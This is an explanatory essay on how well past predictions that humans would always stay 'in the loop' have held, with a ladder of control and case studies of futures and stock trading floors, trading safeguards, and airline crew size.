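# The track record of predictions that humans would always stay in the loop

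## What it means to keep a human in the loop, and how to score a prediction about it

A machine has a human in the loop when a person must make or approve each of its decisions before the decision takes effect. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. A bank clerk who signs every loan that a computer recommends is in the loop. An engineer who watches a factory robot and can press a stop button is not, because the robot acts without the engineer's approval.

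As machines began to make decisions on stock exchanges, in airliners and cars, and about hospital scans and bank loans, people predicted that a human would always make those decisions or at least check them. People now make similar predictions about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by editing files or sending messages. The older predictions can be compared with what happened, but many were worded so loosely that readers can disagree about whether they were right. Judging them fairly requires a scale of human control and some scoring rules.

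### The ladder of control

Suppose a woman asks a bank for $15,000 to repair her roof. The bank's software uses her income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely she is to repay. The bank can divide the work between this software and its staff in at least six ways, listed below from the most staff involvement to the least.

1. Deciding. A loan officer reads her file, perhaps glances at the software's estimate, and says yes or no.
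2. Approving each act. The software proposes a loan at 9 percent, and nothing happens until an officer confirms it. An officer who refuses, or changes the rate, makes an override: a person's decision to replace the machine's output with another.
3. Watching with power to stop. The software grants the loan and schedules the payment for the next morning. An officer sees the day's loans on a screen and can halt any of them before the money leaves.
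4. Handling exceptions. The software settles the clear cases and passes the rest to an officer, for instance when an applicant's stated income does not match her tax record. If the roof owner's file is clean, nobody at the bank sees it.
5. Auditing afterwards. The software settles every case. Each quarter a reviewer pulls a few hundred finished files and looks for errors or unfair treatment. The audit may change how the software treats later applicants, but by then she has spent the money.
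6. Setting limits only. Managers fix the largest loan the software may grant and the share of bad debts they will tolerate. Nobody looks at single cases, before or after.

The largest drop in human control is between approving and monitoring, because a loan officer who falls asleep stops every loan if each one needs approval, but lets every loan through if the officer is only monitoring. In exception handling, the software selects which cases the person sees, so a mistake that it classifies as a clear case never reaches anyone who could catch it.

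A bank can use several levels of human oversight at once. It may let software grant small loans on its own, require an officer's approval for large ones, and audit both. A single verdict on "banking" would mean little, so a scorer has to judge each task separately.

### Where the ladder comes from

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what people do better and what machines do better. Such a list encourages readers to assign each task entirely to whichever side is better at it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, calls the list "well out of date" because sensors and computers have overtaken people at many of the things Fitts said people did better.

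Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described degrees of human control instead. They studied people who remotely operate undersea vehicles to find and recover objects, and how their job changes as a computer takes over more of the work. Their scale has ten levels, from full human control to full automation. The essay *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?* highlights the middle two. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level six, it informs the person of its selection and goes ahead unless the person objects in time. The six rungs above are a coarser version of this scale, with more detail at the far end about what an organisation does after the fact.

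A single ladder hides the fact that parts of the same task can have different levels of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and let each part have its own level. With the roof loan, an officer may make the final choice unaided but depend on software for every figure in the file, so the software has shaped much of the answer before the officer opens it.

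### In the loop and on the loop

Military planners helped spread the now common terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". In a 2009 plan for drones, the US Air Force predicted that "humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, quoted that line and sorted robotic weapons into three classes. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only when a human commands it. One with a human on the loop selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop needs no human input.

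The top two rungs of the loan ladder put a human in the loop, and the watching rung puts a human on the loop. In exception handling, a person is in the loop for the cases the software refers to them and absent from the rest.

Official language is often less exact. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that a 2012 US defence directive uses the term "autonomous weapon system" both for weapons that act without any human input and for weapons under human supervision. An official who follows that usage could mean either kind when promising something about "autonomous weapons".

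Even a precise label may not describe what the person does. The C-RAM is a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, and a US Army publication describes a human operator who certifies each target. Human Rights Watch also cites the robotic warfare expert Peter Singer, who says the operator can only veto a shot, rather than having to approve each one, has about half a second to do so, and is little inclined to challenge the machine. That reluctance is an instance of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, without checking it enough. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with very limited supervision as fully autonomous, however its manual describes the operator's role. The civilian counterpart is nominal review, in which a person formally signs off but rarely examines or changes the result.

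The level of human control can also be a setting on the machine. In 2010, South Korea installed the SGR-1 sentry robot for testing along its border with North Korea. The robot needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode.

### What a scorable prediction contains

A scorer needs to know who made the prediction and when, which task and period it covers, and how involved the person would remain. Few predictions include all of these details.

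Sheridan's claim in *Automation* that automation "has not replaced people and never will" is hard to score because it doesn't specify a task, a period or a rung. The attribution is certain, and the date is nearly so. The text comes from a presidential address to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the professional body for people who study how humans work with machines, which dates the address to 1991. The exact wording may be later, because Hancock, in *The Human Face of Technology*, the 2005 collection that includes the address, explains that some speakers revised their texts from notes.

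The rest of the address suggests that Sheridan expected people to supervise machines, which meant planning the work, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing faults, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Most of that belongs on the watching rung of the ladder or further down. On this reading, Sheridan, who helped invent the ladder, predicted that people would stay in charge of machines, but did not predict that they would approve each decision. If the sentence means only that someone will always work alongside machines, almost nothing could refute it. A stricter reading, that machines never take over anyone's task, was already false when Sheridan spoke, since passengers had long been riding in lifts without an operator.

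Governments have hedged differently. Human Rights Watch quotes a US Department of Defense promise to keep decisions over the use of force under human control "for the foreseeable future", and a 2011 British statement that the defence ministry "currently" had no intention of building weapons that operate without human intervention. Neither phrase sets a date for checking the claim. The British statement was also about an intention, so a later change of policy would not make it false.

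People most often confuse the claim that a workplace will still employ people with the claim that a person will check each decision. Suppose a bank has forty loan officers both before and after it buys software that grants ordinary loans by itself. The officers now advise customers and handle exceptions. The claim about jobs was right, but the claim about checking was wrong. The reverse would be true if the bank dismissed thirty-nine officers and had the last one check every loan.

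A second confusion is between what a machine can do and what people let it do. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, collects cases in which economists judged a task hard to automate and a product soon appeared. In 2013 David Autor and David Dorn put taking orders and waiting tables in that group. Later that year the American restaurant chains Chili's and Applebee's announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. This fairly counts against the claim about taking orders, but not against the whole claim about waiting tables, since tablets can't bring food to the table. Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had listed driving as hard to automate in 2003, and Susskind counts this as another case because a type of driverless car appeared two years later. Susskind concedes in a footnote that those early cars had a low level of autonomy.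 They are evidence against the claim that a computer can't do any of the driving, but they provide very little evidence about whether a person would still sit behind the wheel.

The reason given for a prediction should be scored separately, because a prediction can come true for other reasons. The economists of 2003 held that a programmer must be able to state the rules of a task, and that people cannot state the rules behind much of what they do. Susskind replies that newer systems derive their own rules. One example is a Stanford program that drew on 129,450 past cases and judged as accurately as dermatologists whether a picture of a skin blemish showed cancer. That reply weakens the economists' reason but doesn't settle whether clinics will let the program work alone. They might keep a doctor because patients insist on one, or because of liability, the legal duty to pay for harm when a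 decision goes wrong.

### Four verdicts

A prediction such as "a loan officer will always approve each loan before the bank pays it out" can receive one of four verdicts, depending on what happens.

| Verdict | What the scorer finds at the bank |
|---|---|
| Held | Officers examine each application, and no loan goes out without their approval |
| Failed | Software grants loans in ordinary business, and no officer approves them |
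| Held for part of the task | Officers approve business loans, while software grants small personal loans alone |
| Held in name only | An officer signs each loan but rarely examines or changes the result |

A prediction about practice counts as failed only if the machine does the work routinely, with real customers, and not just in a trial or demonstration. A demonstration is enough to score a prediction as failed if it claimed that no machine could ever do the task.

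"Held in name only" is the hardest verdict to prove. A low override rate is weak evidence for it, because an officer who examines every file carefully would also change very few results if the software were excellent. Better evidence comes from measuring the time officers spend on each file, or from planting known errors in the files and counting how many the officers catch.

### What the method cannot do

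One clear counterexample refutes a prediction that humans will always stay in the loop. Where people still make a decision today, a scorer can report only that the prediction has held so far, because no number of years can confirm "always".

Failed predictions are also repeated more often than correct ones, such as an expert's claim in 1990 that a certain job would still need a person. Susskind's opening examples are all misses, which suits an argument that economists underestimated machines. But we can't tell from them how often economists were wrong, because the list omits the tasks that economists called hard to automate and that people still do. Hindsight also distorts how people read the predictions they remember. Someone who knows that a bank has stopped using loan officers will read "banks will always need people" as a claim about approving loans, though its author may have meant advice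 at the counter. The best protection is to assign the rung from the author's own words before looking at the outcome. If the words allow two readings, each needs its own verdict.

Trading, aviation, radiology, credit and driving are not a random sample of the tasks where people have introduced machines. They attract attention because machines came close enough to working alone to make the need for a human a real question, and because people argued about it in print. The five cases are also not independent, since the same advances in computing reached several of them. A tally such as "three out of five failed" would therefore be a poor basis for odds on the next case. Whether the five make a usable reference class, a set of past cases for estimating how likely a similar new outcome is, is a separate question.

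Many of the predictors had a stake in the answer, from professions forecasting their own survival to manufacturers forecasting a profession's end. Sheridan was addressing a society whose members make their living from the human side of automation. People with a stake can still be right, and those with the most at stake often know the work best, but their interest is a reason to look for the evidence they offered and give less weight to their confidence.

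Predictions that humans would soon be out of the loop have to pass the same test, and many are just as vague. The US Air Force expected that by 2030 people would be the weakest component in a wide array of systems, but it didn't name the systems. The British defence ministry estimated in 2011 that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. That date has passed, but "could be available" is a weak claim. Sheridan complained in his own address that the artificial intelligence others had promised for medical diagnosis and translation had not materialised. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made a similar forecast about radiologists in 2016. A forecast with a deadline fails if the machine hasn't arrived by then, even if it arrives ten years later, just as "a person will always approve each loan" fails once banks routinely approve loans without asking a person.

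## Trading: the claim that markets needed people on a floor

A futures contract commits two parties to trade a set quantity of something, such as cattle or government bonds, at a set price on a later date. For more than a century, people in Chicago traded these contracts by open outcry, standing in a stepped ring called a pit, shouting prices and signalling with their hands. Leo Melamed, the chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), defended this method against computerized trading in a law review article, *The Mechanics of a Commodity Futures Exchange* (1977). In a memoir, *Countdown to Liftoff* (2009), he wrote that the article had claimed futures markets could succeed only with open outcry. The claim has no end date, but it rules out every alternative to open outcry, so one successful futures market without a pit would refute it.

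### What the pit was supposed to supply

Melamed's argument was about liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. A grain company that wants to sell 100 contracts right now needs somebody willing to buy them. If nobody is, the company has to cut its price until a buyer appears. The first half of the argument is that "locals", floor traders who risk their own money, fill this gap by taking the other side of customers' orders. *Electronic futures markets versus floor trading* (Parikh and Lohse, 1995) draws on Melamed's article to describe how they do it. Some locals are scalpers, who offer both to buy and to sell and profit from the small difference between the two prices. Others trade one delivery month against another, or bet on where prices are going.

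The second half is about what Melamed called pit psychology. He imagined a large trader, A, walking into a pit where prices have fallen for half an hour. Everyone knows that A has been buying, and some react before A says a word. B, who has bet on a fall, guesses that A will buy more and push the price up, so B buys at once to save some profit. C, who has losses, guesses that A is about to give up and sell, so C sells first. D, a scalper, buys a contract or two, hoping to resell them seconds later. E is halfway through a two-part trade and completes it early, to be safe. Even if A leaves without trading, the others have traded, and they will have to close their new positions, probably the same day, which means more trades. Melamed argued that an exchange that automates loses this liquidity because a computer cannot reproduce the sight of A walking in.

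The story is plausible, but it proves less than Melamed wanted, because a large number of trades is not the same as liquidity. When C panics and sells to everyone offering to buy, C uses up bids that the grain company might have needed a moment later. The argument also leaves out the trades a pit prevents because people in Tokyo or London can't stand in it.

### How the exchange went from pits to screens

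Melamed dates his change of mind to January 1986. He had just finished writing a science fiction novel about a computer that serves five planets, and he was watching clerks run back and forth with paper orders for the pit that traded futures on the S&P 500 share index. If he could imagine that computer, he thought, somebody could surely build one that passed orders to a screen. He also had a commercial motive. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie 2015), a history based largely on interviews with the people involved, reports that he worried traders in East Asia would send their orders to London when it was night in Chicago.

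The exchange belonged to its members, so electronic trading needed the votes of the people who worked in the pits. Melamed named the project Post Market Trade to make it sound harmless. The members approved it in October 1987, on the condition that the system would never trade a pit's products while that pit was open. The leadership also promised them 70 percent of the profits, according to Gorham (2011) in *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading*. The news company Reuters built the system, which opened in June 1992 as Globex and ran from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m.

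For several years, Melamed's 1977 position seemed right. Parikh and Lohse reported that Globex traded about 6,000 contracts a day, roughly 1 percent of the total, while the CME's pits traded more than 550,000. Entering an order on Globex took five to ten seconds. The researchers granted that night hours explained some of the low volume, but they mostly blamed the lack of human contact. They expected that moving a futures exchange to screens would probably hurt liquidity and volume. Neither made a living in a pit, so self-interest can't fully explain why people made this forecast.

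They had given more weight to the less important factors, as became clear once a screen could compete with a pit during the day. In September 1997 the CME launched the E-Mini, a Globex contract on the S&P 500 that was one-fifth the size of the pit's contract. Melamed argued that the promise of 1987 did not cover it because it was formally a different product. The exchange put more than a hundred Globex terminals on a structure overlooking the pit. Traders worked in pairs, one shouting below and one typing above, and profited whenever the two prices differed. Volume in the electronic contract soon began to overtake the pit's.

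The pit's defenders and Globex's designers had disagreed about where traders should be, but both assumed that a person would make each trade. MacKenzie found the same assumption in every early automation plan he knew of. The price gaps lasted only moments and Globex filled orders first come, first served, so traders competed on speed. At least two firms reprogrammed joysticks from computer games to beat rivals who used keyboards. The move from pit to screen had left a human in the loop, but other firms removed the human by writing programs that read the data meant for the screen, worked out a response and sent back the equivalent of keystrokes.

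### The contest for the Bund

The strongest test of Melamed's claim took place in Europe, where a floor-based exchange and a screen-based one competed for the same product. The London International Financial Futures Exchange (LIFFE) had traded futures on the Bund, the German government's benchmark bond, in a pit since 1988, and by the early 1990s they were its busiest contract. In 1990 a new German exchange, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), listed the same contract for trading only on screens. Gorham writes that experienced observers expected it to fail, because traders go where other traders already are, and a newcomer had almost never taken a busy contract from an established exchange.

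DTB traded 5 million Bund contracts in its first year, helped by orders from the banks that owned it. LIFFE grew just as quickly and kept about two-thirds of the market. In 1996 the US futures regulator let DTB place terminals in America. In 1997 and 1998 DTB cut its fees and gave foreign participants free terminals, and traders moved to it. By the end of 1998 LIFFE's Bund volume was close to zero, while DTB had traded more than 140 million contracts that year, almost five times its 1996 total.

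The contest refutes the claim that a liquid futures market needs a pit. LIFFE had locals, open outcry and a head start of about two years, and it still lost the Bund business to DTB. The contest doesn't show how much of DTB's victory came from the screen itself and how much from low fees and free equipment, though fees were easier to cut without a floor to pay for. DTB was a new exchange, so its win also refuted Melamed's fallback position. In the early 1980s he had told Junius Peake, who ran a planned electronic exchange called INTEX, that automation could succeed only at an established futures exchange.

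INTEX opened in October 1984, traded 142 gold contracts on its first day and soon failed. Its failure was weaker evidence for the floor than it seemed, because the people who had predicted it were in a position to help cause it. Gorham says the main cause was pressure from the big American exchanges on brokerage firms, including hints that a firm sending trades to INTEX could lose its good booth space in Chicago.

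Chicago's exchanges moved trading off the floor because they feared losing it to electronic rivals, as LIFFE had lost trading in Bund futures to DTB. In 2003 and 2004, Eurex, which had succeeded DTB, and LIFFE, which was by then electronic, announced plans to compete for Chicago's main products. The CME's leaders told traders in its largest pit, which handled Eurodollar interest-rate futures, that they would close it unless at least a quarter of the trading moved to Globex. The shift went faster than even the leaders expected. CME Group (2015) reported that open outcry had fallen to 1 percent of its futures volume by February 2015, about the share that Globex had held twenty years earlier. The company then set 6 July 2015 as the last day for most of its futures pits.

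Floor traders still hoped that options, at least, would always need a pit, because they come in such complicated combinations. An option gives its buyer the right, but not the duty, to trade at a set price. Fortune (2016) reported that daily floor volume in New York options had dropped 53 percent in little over a year, to 7,500 contracts. The traders' argument may still have been partly right. Gousgounis and Onur (2016), who studied the closure of the futures pits, suggested that unusual trading strategies may have lost liquidity when the pits closed, or may already have moved to large trades that the parties negotiate privately. In May 2021 CME Group announced that it would permanently close most of the remaining pits but keep the one for Eurodollar options. The prediction about options has therefore held for a small part of options trading, although the one about futures failed.

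### The New York Stock Exchange keeps its floor

Every stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a specialist, a dealer on the floor who ran its auction and traded with the firm's money when buyers and sellers did not match. In 1976 Peake and two colleagues proposed an electronic auction for American shares. Brokers and dealers replied, as quoted in Melamed's memoir, that it "would destroy the finest capital market mechanism in the world". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had asked for automation, gave way in 1979 after heavy lobbying by the NYSE and others. For decades after that, the exchange argued that the public would get worse prices without the floor, because specialists supplied judgement and capital.

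Some evidence supported the claim that markets needed people on a floor. *Automated Versus Floor Trading* (2000) compared the cost of trading shares in similar firms on the automated Paris exchange and in New York. After adjusting for several differences between the two, it found that trading cost 14 basis points more in Paris, or $14 on a $10,000 trade. But Paris and New York differ in many ways besides the floor, and a comparison of two cities can't adjust for them all.

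Others thought the floor's defenders were protecting their income. In *Why Some Dealers and Exchanges Have Been Slow to Automate*, Peterffy and Battan (2002) told the SEC that some specialists improperly exploited the time and place advantages of a manual market. In the version from Interactive Brokers, they wrote that exchanges were understandably unwilling to "hand over large satchels of money" for technology that might cut their members' profits. Peterffy also had a financial interest, since he had founded Interactive Brokers, an automated broker. The floor's financial interest is a good explanation of why human trading lasted as long as it did, but a weaker guide to whether its defenders' arguments were true. Testing those arguments required finding out what happened when the people left.

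Traders on the NYSE floor have lost most of their old work. In late 2006 and early 2007 the exchange introduced a "hybrid market", in which computers filled ordinary orders at once and traders on the floor stepped in at certain moments, such as after a sharp price move. In 2008 it replaced specialists with "designated market makers", who must keep trading orderly but no longer see each incoming order before everyone else. *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) examines how the exchange fitted algorithms into the life of the floor. Today the market makers oversee the auctions that open and close the day, and floor brokers handle large orders for clients, above all at the close. Nobody on the floor approves ordinary trades between the auctions, so the claim that markets needed people there held for only part of the task.

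### What happened when the floor closed in 2020

On 18 March 2020, after several people tested positive for Covid-19, the NYSE's parent company announced that it would close the floor (Congressional Research Service, *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*, 2020). Trading was fully electronic from 23 March until the floor reopened on 26 May with a limited number of people.

The closure gave researchers a rare opportunity because a virus had forced it, so nobody had chosen the date to support an argument about whether floor traders were useful. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) used a difference-in-differences design, which measured how trading in the affected stocks changed when the floor closed and subtracted the change in a control group over the same period. This removes the effect of any panic that hit every stock equally. The remaining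 difference is the effect of losing the floor, provided that nothing else affected the two groups differently.

Without the floor, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors grew. A pricing error is the difference between a trade's price and an estimate of what the stock was worth at that moment. *Not so fast, robots*, a news release from the School of Management at Roesch's university, UB, reports that these errors grew by 2 to 6 percent in NYSE stocks. At that rate, an error of 10 cents a share would become 10.2 to 10.6 cents. The researchers also compared two different kinds of partial reopening and concluded that people who meet in person pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch's second reason is that clients can give a broker some latitude in carrying out an order.

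This is the best evidence that people on a floor still added something. Its main weakness is the date, 23 March, when the American market hit its low for the year and the Federal Reserve announced vast new support for credit markets. Both events could have affected the two groups of stocks unequally. The partial reopenings reduce this problem because they came in calmer weeks. The finding also partly supports Melamed's reason, though not his prediction. People in a room do exchange something that a screen does not carry, but the market kept working without it, with slightly worse prices.

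The floor also appears to have made some closing prices less accurate. *Vestigial Tails?* (2021) examined the closing auction, where NYSE floor brokers can submit orders later than anyone can on the rival Nasdaq exchange. Price moves in the NYSE's auction were more likely to reverse afterwards, a sign that late orders had pushed the closing price away from its proper level, and evidence from the 2020 closure supported the floor as the cause. The two papers can both be right, because the freedom that lets a broker wait for a good price also lets a trader unload a large order in the last minutes.

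While its floor was shut, the NYSE published a study that credited floor traders with saving investors millions of dollars a day, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* The same article reports that the closure had not significantly reduced the exchange's market share, which suggests that few customers valued the floor enough to move their orders when it closed.

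### What replaced a person's approval

An average CME pit trader made 60 trades an hour, but a program can make thousands a second, too many for a person to approve one by one. Waiting for approval would also usually cost more than the check was worth. Exchanges, brokers and regulators have replaced individual approval with three kinds of control. Pre-trade limits automatically block an order if it is too large, too far from the current price or beyond what the firm can afford. A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. A trading halt stops all trading in a stock, or in the whole market, for a fixed time. These controls belong near the bottom of the ladder of control, among the limits that managers set in advance, with a person on the loop for emergencies.

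Two accidents did much to shape them. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a fund manager started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Minis, each equivalent to about $50,000 of shares. By about 2:41, MacKenzie writes, the programs that had been buying these contracts were trying to sell them as fast as they could. Share prices fell by more than 5 percent in five minutes. Accenture fell from around $40.50 to one cent, and Sotheby's rose from $34 to $99,999.99. By three o'clock prices had almost completely recovered.

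People were on the loop during this "flash crash". Built-in risk limits shut down many trading algorithms, and human supervisors switched off others. Each of these decisions was sensible for the firm that made it. But a trading program that stops also withdraws its offers to buy, and when many stopped together there was almost nobody left to trade with. The only orders remaining in some stocks were placeholders at one cent or $99,999.99, which no one had expected to fill. Unlike a factory's stop button, which makes things safer, one firm's stop in a market can make things worse for everyone else, which is the argument for halts that apply to all firms at once.

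The recovery began after the CME's system automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, which was too short for anyone to review a trade but long enough for buyers to return. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for any large stock that moved 10 percent within five minutes, and it later banned the placeholder quotes. Since 2013, each stock has had a price band that moves with its price during the day, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. Market-wide halts were introduced after the 1987 crash, and regulators tightened them after 2010. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 now stops share trading for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020.

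Pre-trade limits became a legal duty in the same period. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check every order automatically before sending it, including orders from customers' own programs. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 but had proposed it in January, before the crash, so the crash can't have prompted the proposal.

Knight Capital, one of the largest share dealers in America, had a limit on paper but did not enforce it. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to copy new software to one of Knight's eight order-routing servers before trading opened on 1 August 2012. The new software reused a signal that, on the server without the update, activated a program Knight had abandoned years before. That program kept sending orders because it did not register that earlier ones had been filled. In about 45 minutes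 it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million. At the pit's pace of 60 trades an hour, one person would have needed over thirty years of full-time work to make that many.

Knight had people watching, and its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made matters worse. The account that filled up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit didn't automatically stop orders, so enforcing it depended on someone noticing. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule. Kill switches were a leading topic at an SEC meeting that October, and American exchanges later offered them. The European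 Union has required algorithmic trading firms to have them since 2018. Knight merged in 2013 with Getco, a firm that had started out exploiting price gaps between the E-Mini and the pit.

### Programs that choose their own trades

The high-speed algorithms of 2010 followed strategies that people had written, whereas AI agents can choose what to buy as well as when. Scopino (2015), a staff lawyer at the US futures regulator, predicted that artificial agents would probably displace the human advisers and brokers who stand between customers and the futures markets. By 2025 the brokerage firm Alpaca offered software that let a language model place orders in a customer's account. That autumn a start-up, Nof1, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human approval. Four lost money. The trial was too small to show which model trades well, but it showed that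 agents can trade with real money on a live market with nobody in the loop.

Whether an agent's owner must confirm each order now depends largely on how the owner and the broker set up the software. Under the market access rule, an order for American shares meets the same automatic limits at the broker whether a person, a fixed algorithm or a language model chose the trade. Those limits can catch an order that is too big, but not a foolish order of ordinary size. If the agent trades unattended, nobody may notice a foolish order until the owner reads the account statement.

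## Aviation: the claim that airliners will always need pilots

Airline pilots at cruise, unlike people overseeing high-speed trading, have time to follow what the machine is doing. For most of a flight the autopilot holds the altitude, speed and course, so the pilots are already "on the loop", supervising the autopilot instead of flying by hand.

Some people who say that airliners will always need pilots mean that flying safely requires a certain minimum crew. Others mean that at least one pilot will always be aboard. Airlines have refuted the first claim several times by flying safely with smaller crews. The second has held so far for every airliner in service.

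### From five in the cockpit to two

A long-distance airliner of the 1940s could carry two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. Airlines dropped the radio operator first, who handled messages in Morse code, once voice radio let pilots talk to the ground themselves. The navigator worked out the aircraft's position over oceans from the stars and radio signals. Airlines dropped that job mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, as they fitted inertial navigation systems, which calculate position from the aircraft's accelerations.

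The flight engineer ran the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure from a separate panel. This job lasted longest, partly because American rules from the late 1940s required an engineer on airliners above 80,000 pounds, however easy the aircraft were to operate. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of workload. The dispute over crew size lasted from 1947 to 1981, according to *The third man*, the FAA's history of it (Komons, 1987).

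The last round of the dispute over crew size was about the DC-9-80, a twin-engine jet that the FAA certified for two pilots in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), an American union, objected. In March 1981 President Reagan gave three experts 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly it and the jets due to follow it. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, set out both sides' arguments before ruling on them.

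Supporters of three-person crews said that a third person added a margin of safety when the workload was high, by looking out for other aircraft, coping with unreliable automation or helping if a pilot fell ill. Most of them did not call two-person crews unsafe, but they criticized the FAA's tests, which they said ignored mental workload, used test pilots instead of pilots who fly ordinary routes, and left out the worst cases. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed so much work that a third person would get bored and distract the other two.

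Both sides cited statistics. In a 1969 study by United Air Lines and ALPA, the third crew member noticed significantly more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot did. Boeing's figures showed a better safety record for jets with two-person crews. A critic at Western Airlines replied that Boeing had skewed the result by how it chose which accidents to blame on crews, and that the official accident causes favoured three-person crews. Individual pilots' opinions were no better a guide. McLucas and colleagues found that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

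The task force compiled its own accident data and concluded that two-person crews had at least as good a record as three-person crews. In 1980, aircraft with two crew made 42 percent of scheduled airline departures, and American carriers flew more than four million passenger flights without a fatal accident. That year's record can't show which crew size was safer, because aircraft with three crew had no fatal accidents either.

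The three experts unanimously agreed that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80. They expected the same of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development, and said a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They accepted part of the criticism of the tests and recommended adding airline pilots to the FAA's certification teams. They declined to attribute either side's position to financial interest, pointing out that unnecessary crew could bankrupt the airlines that employ pilots and that crashes would ruin the manufacturers.

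Boeing and Airbus went on to design their airliners for two pilots, including very large ones such as the 747-400 of 1989. American passenger airlines, by then flying with two pilots, went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. Two pilots are therefore enough for a level of safety that airlines had not reached when many crews had three. Much of the improvement came from collision-avoidance systems, better warnings of high ground and better training, so a third crew member might still have made flights safer.

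The claim that the new jets needed three people therefore failed. But ALPA had not said that airliners would always need three, and it conceded in 1981 that a third crew member might one day become unnecessary. The union now defends the second pilot, and its *Maintain Pilot Staffing Levels* calls a crew of two the necessary minimum. Removing the second pilot is a different kind of step from removing the engineer, because it takes away two protections that the earlier change left in place. Two pilots can check each other's work, and either can land the aircraft alone.

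### Two ways to fly with one pilot

Manufacturers have proposed two ways to fly airliners with fewer pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are aboard, but during cruise one sleeps while the other flies alone for up to two and a half hours. The aim is to reduce the need for the third or fourth pilot that long flights now carry so that the crew can take turns resting. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies from take-off to landing, perhaps with help from staff on the ground. Both proposals keep at least one pilot aboard, so adopting them would not disprove the prediction that airliners will always have one.

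European rules currently require two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in any jet, and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a project to write rules for the cruise proposal, provided it is at least as safe as flying with today's crews.

The manufacturers argue that pilots have little to do in cruise, that existing automation already allows one person to manage long stretches of it, and that new equipment would cover the rest. The design aims Airbus set out in 2022 included coping with a pilot who collapses or dozes off, giving more help with system failures, lowering the risk of error and providing a safe way to take a toilet break. The cruise proposal has a precedent in controlled rest, which already allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The proposal would make that period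 about three times as long and a planned part of the flight.

### What the European study found

Dutch and German aerospace research centres studied both proposals for EASA and published their results in June 2025. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the cruise proposal. They took a description of how two pilots handle about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, and worked out what would change in each if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep. In the other, pilots had to deal with technical failures and a medical emergency in an A350 simulator.

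#### Incapacitation

Pilots are trained to watch each other for signs of illness. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes, and a minute and a half on average, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues used that as the standard for any device that replaces the second pilot, and found none that meets it. Eye trackers may fail in some light or with sunglasses. Pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to the body. Software that looks for odd control inputs has little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for a long time. A flight attendant could check every fifteen minutes, but that is a long time to wait for help, and cargo flights have no attendants.

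How often this would matter depends on what counts as incapacitation. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), the companion study of single-pilot flights, cites a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours, or one in about 22 million hours. Pilots in the survey reported subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand hours, or once every 500 hours. The second rate is over 40,000 times the first. The survey did not define "subtle", and the answers probably include pilots who were just very tired, but the proposal would also have to guard against a tired pilot alone at the controls.

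The same report gives American accident data for 1980 to 1989, which list 32 cases of pilot incapacitation on charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft each time. But the charter aircraft of the 1980s could not land themselves, so these figures are stronger evidence that flying without a backup is dangerous than that the backup must be human.

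#### Fatigue and waking up

In the A320 experiment, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots rated the workload as comfortable or lower and said they were bored throughout. This fits the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

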